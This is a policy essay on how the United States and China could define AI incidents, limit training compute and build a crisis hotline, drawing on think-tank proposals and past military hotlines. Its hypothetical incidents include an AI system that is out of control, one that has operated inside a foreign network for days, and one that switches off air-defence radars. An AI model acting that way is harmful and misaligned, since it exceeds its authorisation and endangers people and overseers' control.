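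*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Australian episode would probably not meet that definition. It would probably count under *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The two definitions serve different purposes, since a domestic regulator wants to learn from near misses, while an official with an emergency line to Beijing wants to reserve it for urgent cases.

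Even the narrower definition leaves negotiators much to settle. If a company discovers on Friday that its model has been inside a foreign network since Monday, a 24-hour deadline could already have passed or could just be starting. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* calls for a definition that is precise yet adaptable, which is sensible but hard to achieve in a text that must be signed by two governments that distrust each other.

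A limit on training raises the silo problem again. Suppose the leaders agree that no company may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. One company uses 7 × 10²⁶ operations for initial training and 4 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by practising tasks. It uses another 2 × 10²⁶ to run an older model that writes those tasks.

| What counts as the training run | Total operations | Within the limit? |
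|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 7 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Initial training and reinforcement learning | 11 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Both, plus writing the practice tasks | 13 × 10²⁶ | No |

Two heads of government almost certainly would not ask about this, though an engineer would within minutes. Basic terms are also unsettled. Before the September talks, the industry analyst Paul Triolo expected officials to try to agree on terms "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

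"Major military action" may be the hardest of the three, because software can do serious damage without firing anything. If an AI system switches off a country's air-defence radars for an hour, officers could reasonably disagree over whether that is major. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests that only humans should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Because the rule depends on the target, nobody would have to judge how large the attack is, though the two sides would still have to agree on which infrastructure it covers.

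Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together. Otherwise, both could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Sisson and Jiang take part in a long-running Track II dialogue, and neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Kimmel sees the same ambiguity in Xi's phrase "secure and controllable", which could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreigners.

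When leaders settle such words alone, each bureaucracy is likely to choose the reading that burdens it least, which then looks like cheating to the other side. Negotiators could find many of these differences in interpretation beforehand by asking American and Chinese experts to classify the same twenty imaginary cases separately. They could then write rules for the cases on which the two teams disagreed.

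Perry World House thinks people often overstate the risk that AI will change too fast for an agreement to last, at least for military uses, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. It also points out that many AI standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing a classified programme. The slow pace of military adoption is less reassuring for limits on training, where companies move much faster than armies.

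The governments also need someone to draft the agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. China has several agencies with a claim to responsibility for the issue and no clearly empowered body to judge the risks of frontier models. Asia Society concludes that under these conditions an endorsement from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

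### What the two governments announced

In September 2026, each government described the incident channel in one sentence. Bessent said it would let either side quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes reported that, by mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The channel has no enforcement or verification, and does not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. Vague terms are less of a problem in such a measure than in a limit on weapons, because a warning can be useful even if its terms are not perfectly defined. The channel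 still depends on one country sending the warning and the other responding.

### The call in February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two militaries had set up a crisis telephone link in 2008, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

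Elmgren and Koh report that American calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing had also gone unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Low-ranking officers have little freedom to act on their own. If she is right, better telephones will not help much. Calls on the defence link also require 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, but Sisson and Jiang worry about incidents that leave minutes to decide whether an attack is under way.

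Two leaders could privately agree to authorise their duty officers in advance to reply at once with one of a few fixed messages. Jiang suggests an officer could report that an unusual AI operation was accidental, that nobody authorised it, or that the government is still investigating. The officer would not need to explain anything or accept blame. The orders could stay secret, and regular tests would show whether officials were following them.

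Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, notes that the US-China defence link did reportedly help in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, reportedly promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any attack. Researchers know little about how often such links work, because most of the conversations are classified.

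### Designs for the channel

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline before the two governments took up the idea, drawing on the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The 1971 agreement also required warnings of some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that the two countries could similarly announce major training runs and new military AI systems in advance. Such notice would make the channel more informative but much harder to agree on. A company's next training run is a commercial secret, and announcing it would let a rival government know when to expect a more powerful model.

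Elmgren and Koh propose a lighter, voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts about shared risks, such as a system out of control or criminals stealing a model. Governments would use other channels to discuss attacks that one of them had plainly ordered. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel in use. Elmgren and Koh also want civilian agencies to run it, because military contacts tend to suffer first when relations worsen. One possible arrangement pairs the State Department and CAISI with China's Foreign Ministry and its internet regulator.

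Jiang, by contrast, wants a dedicated military hotline. He imagines one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistaking the response for an attack. A warning sent through diplomats would do little good if it didn't reach the generals before they had to decide what to do. The strongest arrangement may be a civilian line with an agreed way to reach military commanders quickly, but it would have to work in both capitals at once.

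*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a broader approach than the lighter design, which Elmgren also co-wrote. Both proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The broader one uses as its model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The dialogue would serve four purposes.

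1. Develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange routine information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Review incidents together afterwards.

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the governments would phase in the parts. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

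The maritime talks support this only in part. They began three years before the Hainan collision and did not prevent it. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A body with that record could write definitions and review old incidents, because that work can be delayed. But the notification line should be able to keep working when the meetings stop, so that emergency warnings still get through.

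Working out the definitions is also the most valuable part of the design. Officials who have spent a year arguing over hypothetical incidents would know whom to call about a real one and have some idea what the other side meant by its answer.

### What officials could discuss first

Kimmel's 2026 poll of seven former US officials and six Track II participants gives some indication of where to start. Respondents rated each topic from 1 to 5 on how feasible progress was and on how valuable it would be. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw good prospects only for nuclear risk and open-source software.

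The topics with the highest combined scores were slightly different: AI's help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. So three of these four topics ranked highly because of their value, although the former officials doubted that talks on them would make much progress.

These results warrant a lot of caution. Kimmel recruited the participants through personal connections and referrals. All seven officials had served on the American side, so the poll provides little evidence of what Beijing would accept. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 moves the average by 0.57 points, easily enough to reorder the list. The poll is best treated as the judgement of a few experienced people, several of whom have watched earlier talks fail.

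*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and keep them under control. Senior officials would attend to give the experts some authority. The two sides would not negotiate terms or trade concessions, and export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict open models would stay off the agenda.

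They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In their view, Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to keep control of these weapons and would have kept humans in control regardless of the other. "What was negotiated was the timing and context of the announcement", they write, not whether either side would follow the policy.

This approach is attractive because it needs no inspectors or vote in Congress, and a new president would have little to renounce. It also suits dangers that each country wants to reduce regardless of what the other does, such as a model that helps terrorists make a virus. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further by placing some constraints on both countries' AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander think that asks too much of governments that trust each other so little.

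They are probably right about the first few meetings. But if two countries would each rather race than slow down alone, an exchange in which each does only what it already wants to do cannot produce a joint limit on training. Each would accept that limit only in return for the other's restraint, so they would still need bargaining, definitions and inspectors.
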